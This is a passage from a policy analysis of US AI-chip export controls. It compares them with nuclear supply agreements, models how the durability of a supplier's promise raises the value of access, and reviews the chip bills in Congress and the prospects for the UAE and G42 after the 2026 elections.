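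Suppliers also relax terms when other interests intervene. Miller notes that the United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s and later waived them for geopolitical reasons. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found very little evidence that concern about proliferation decided which countries received civil nuclear help, and that strategic interests explained much more. The easing of the chip rules fits this pattern, since BIS cited the UAE's military support against Iran.

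The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how party politics can end an agreement. President Obama made it without a treaty vote in the Senate, and President Trump left it in 2018. A review on ISSF, a forum for security scholars, discusses Miller's later book and remarks on how tempting presidents find it to abandon the other party's commitments. Anderson and colleagues argue that partisan division makes every US offer less convincing, because a state that gives up a weapons program gives up something lasting. Miller (2019) recommends that Washington provide prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once it strikes a bargain. A chip buyer could likewise ask for early deliveries, but these would use up the supplier's leverage.

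Chip policy has changed even faster than policy toward Iran. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Framework within four months of its publication, and later loosened its own rules on H200 sales to China and on G42. Recipients have had little cause to complain because the changes mostly favored them, but the changes show that the current terms depend on who is in office.

This uncertainty makes access less valuable to the recipient. Suppose access is worth 10 a year for ten years if the terms survive. If there is a 20% chance each year that the supplier will cancel them, the recipient can expect about 3.6 years of access, worth 36. If the chance is 2%, it can expect about nine years, worth 90. In this example, a supplier that could make its promise durable could ask for conditions two and a half times as burdensome.

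Congress could provide some of that durability, but it should not write every detail into law, because a fixed performance threshold would go out of date within a few years. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Congress sets the conditions and the review procedure, and the executive branch negotiates each agreement. A similar chip law could require minimum security standards, a notice period before a cutoff and a vote on large agreements, while BIS kept the technical limits up to date.

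### The chip bills in Congress

Lawmakers' proposed bills are narrower and mostly aim to stop the executive branch from being too generous to China. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China and other embargoed countries. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December. BIS included a similar provision in its H200 rule a month later, but BIS can also remove it.

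The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. This would put one of the most practical compliance checks into law, so a later administration could not drop it just by issuing a press release.

The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest to the review Congress gives nuclear agreements. It would let congressional committees examine and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as Congress reviews arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, which shows that members of both parties are concerned about chip sales. But the bill would not give Congress a similar vote on an agreement with a partner such as the UAE.

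Supporters of tighter controls turned to the defense bill again in late 2026 because Congress passes one every year. On December 3, lawmakers were still considering stricter chip controls for the bill and seeking President Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Any chip measure will lapse if it has not become law by January 2027, and so will the bill on remote access.

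Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. The first effect will probably be scrutiny, since the majority party chairs the committees and can issue subpoenas. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the UAE rule, is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees export controls. G42's approval expires on April 6, so BIS will have to decide whether to renew it while Congress is asking what the company promised in return.

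Legislation will be harder, because Trump can veto a bill and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, and therefore many Republican votes. Measures on China have the best chance of winning those votes. Conditions on sales to the Gulf would divide the parties more, because they would reverse agreements that the president made himself.

The UAE might still gain from a vote. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and any later president could withdraw what BIS granted in 2026. A law or an agreement that Congress approved would be harder to undo. The Democrats whose votes the UAE would need have criticized its current terms as too loose, so a lasting agreement would probably impose stricter conditions than G42 faces now.
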